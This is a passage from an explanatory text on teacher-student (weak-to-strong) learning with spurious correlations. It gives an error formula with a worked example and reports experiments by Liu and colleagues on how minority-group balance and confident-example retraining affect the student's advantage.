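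$$p + m\left(\tfrac12 - \eta_\ell\right)^2 \text{ for the teacher and}\quad 1 + m\,(\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2 \text{ for the student.}$$

Here $p$ is at least 2 and grows with the number of group-related features that the teacher mixes with the causal ones, and $m$ measures how far apart the groups are in those features. Take $p = 2$, $m = 20$ and $\eta_\ell = 0.4$. The teacher's error is 2.2. The student's error is 1 if its data have the same minority share, but rises to 2.8, worse than the teacher's, if the share is 0.1. More unlabelled records would not change this, because the loss comes from noise in the teacher's weights, and the student copies that noise.

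Liu and colleagues tested these predictions on four image-classification datasets. Adding minority images to the student's data increased the student's advantage when the teacher had learned from balanced data. When the teacher had learned from biased data, the advantage was largest if the student's data were equally biased, and it shrank as those data became more balanced. Balancing the data, a standard remedy when the labels are correct, can therefore reduce the student's advantage when a biased model supplies the labels.

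The researchers also retrained the student on the examples where it was most confident, using a loss that penalises confident disagreement with the teacher less severely. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons and required no labels showing which images belonged to the minority. When the teacher was biased and the student's data were balanced, the confident examples tended to include fewer minority images. The selection thus removed many of the images that broke the spurious correlation and made the student's data more like the teacher's, which, according to the theory, should help.
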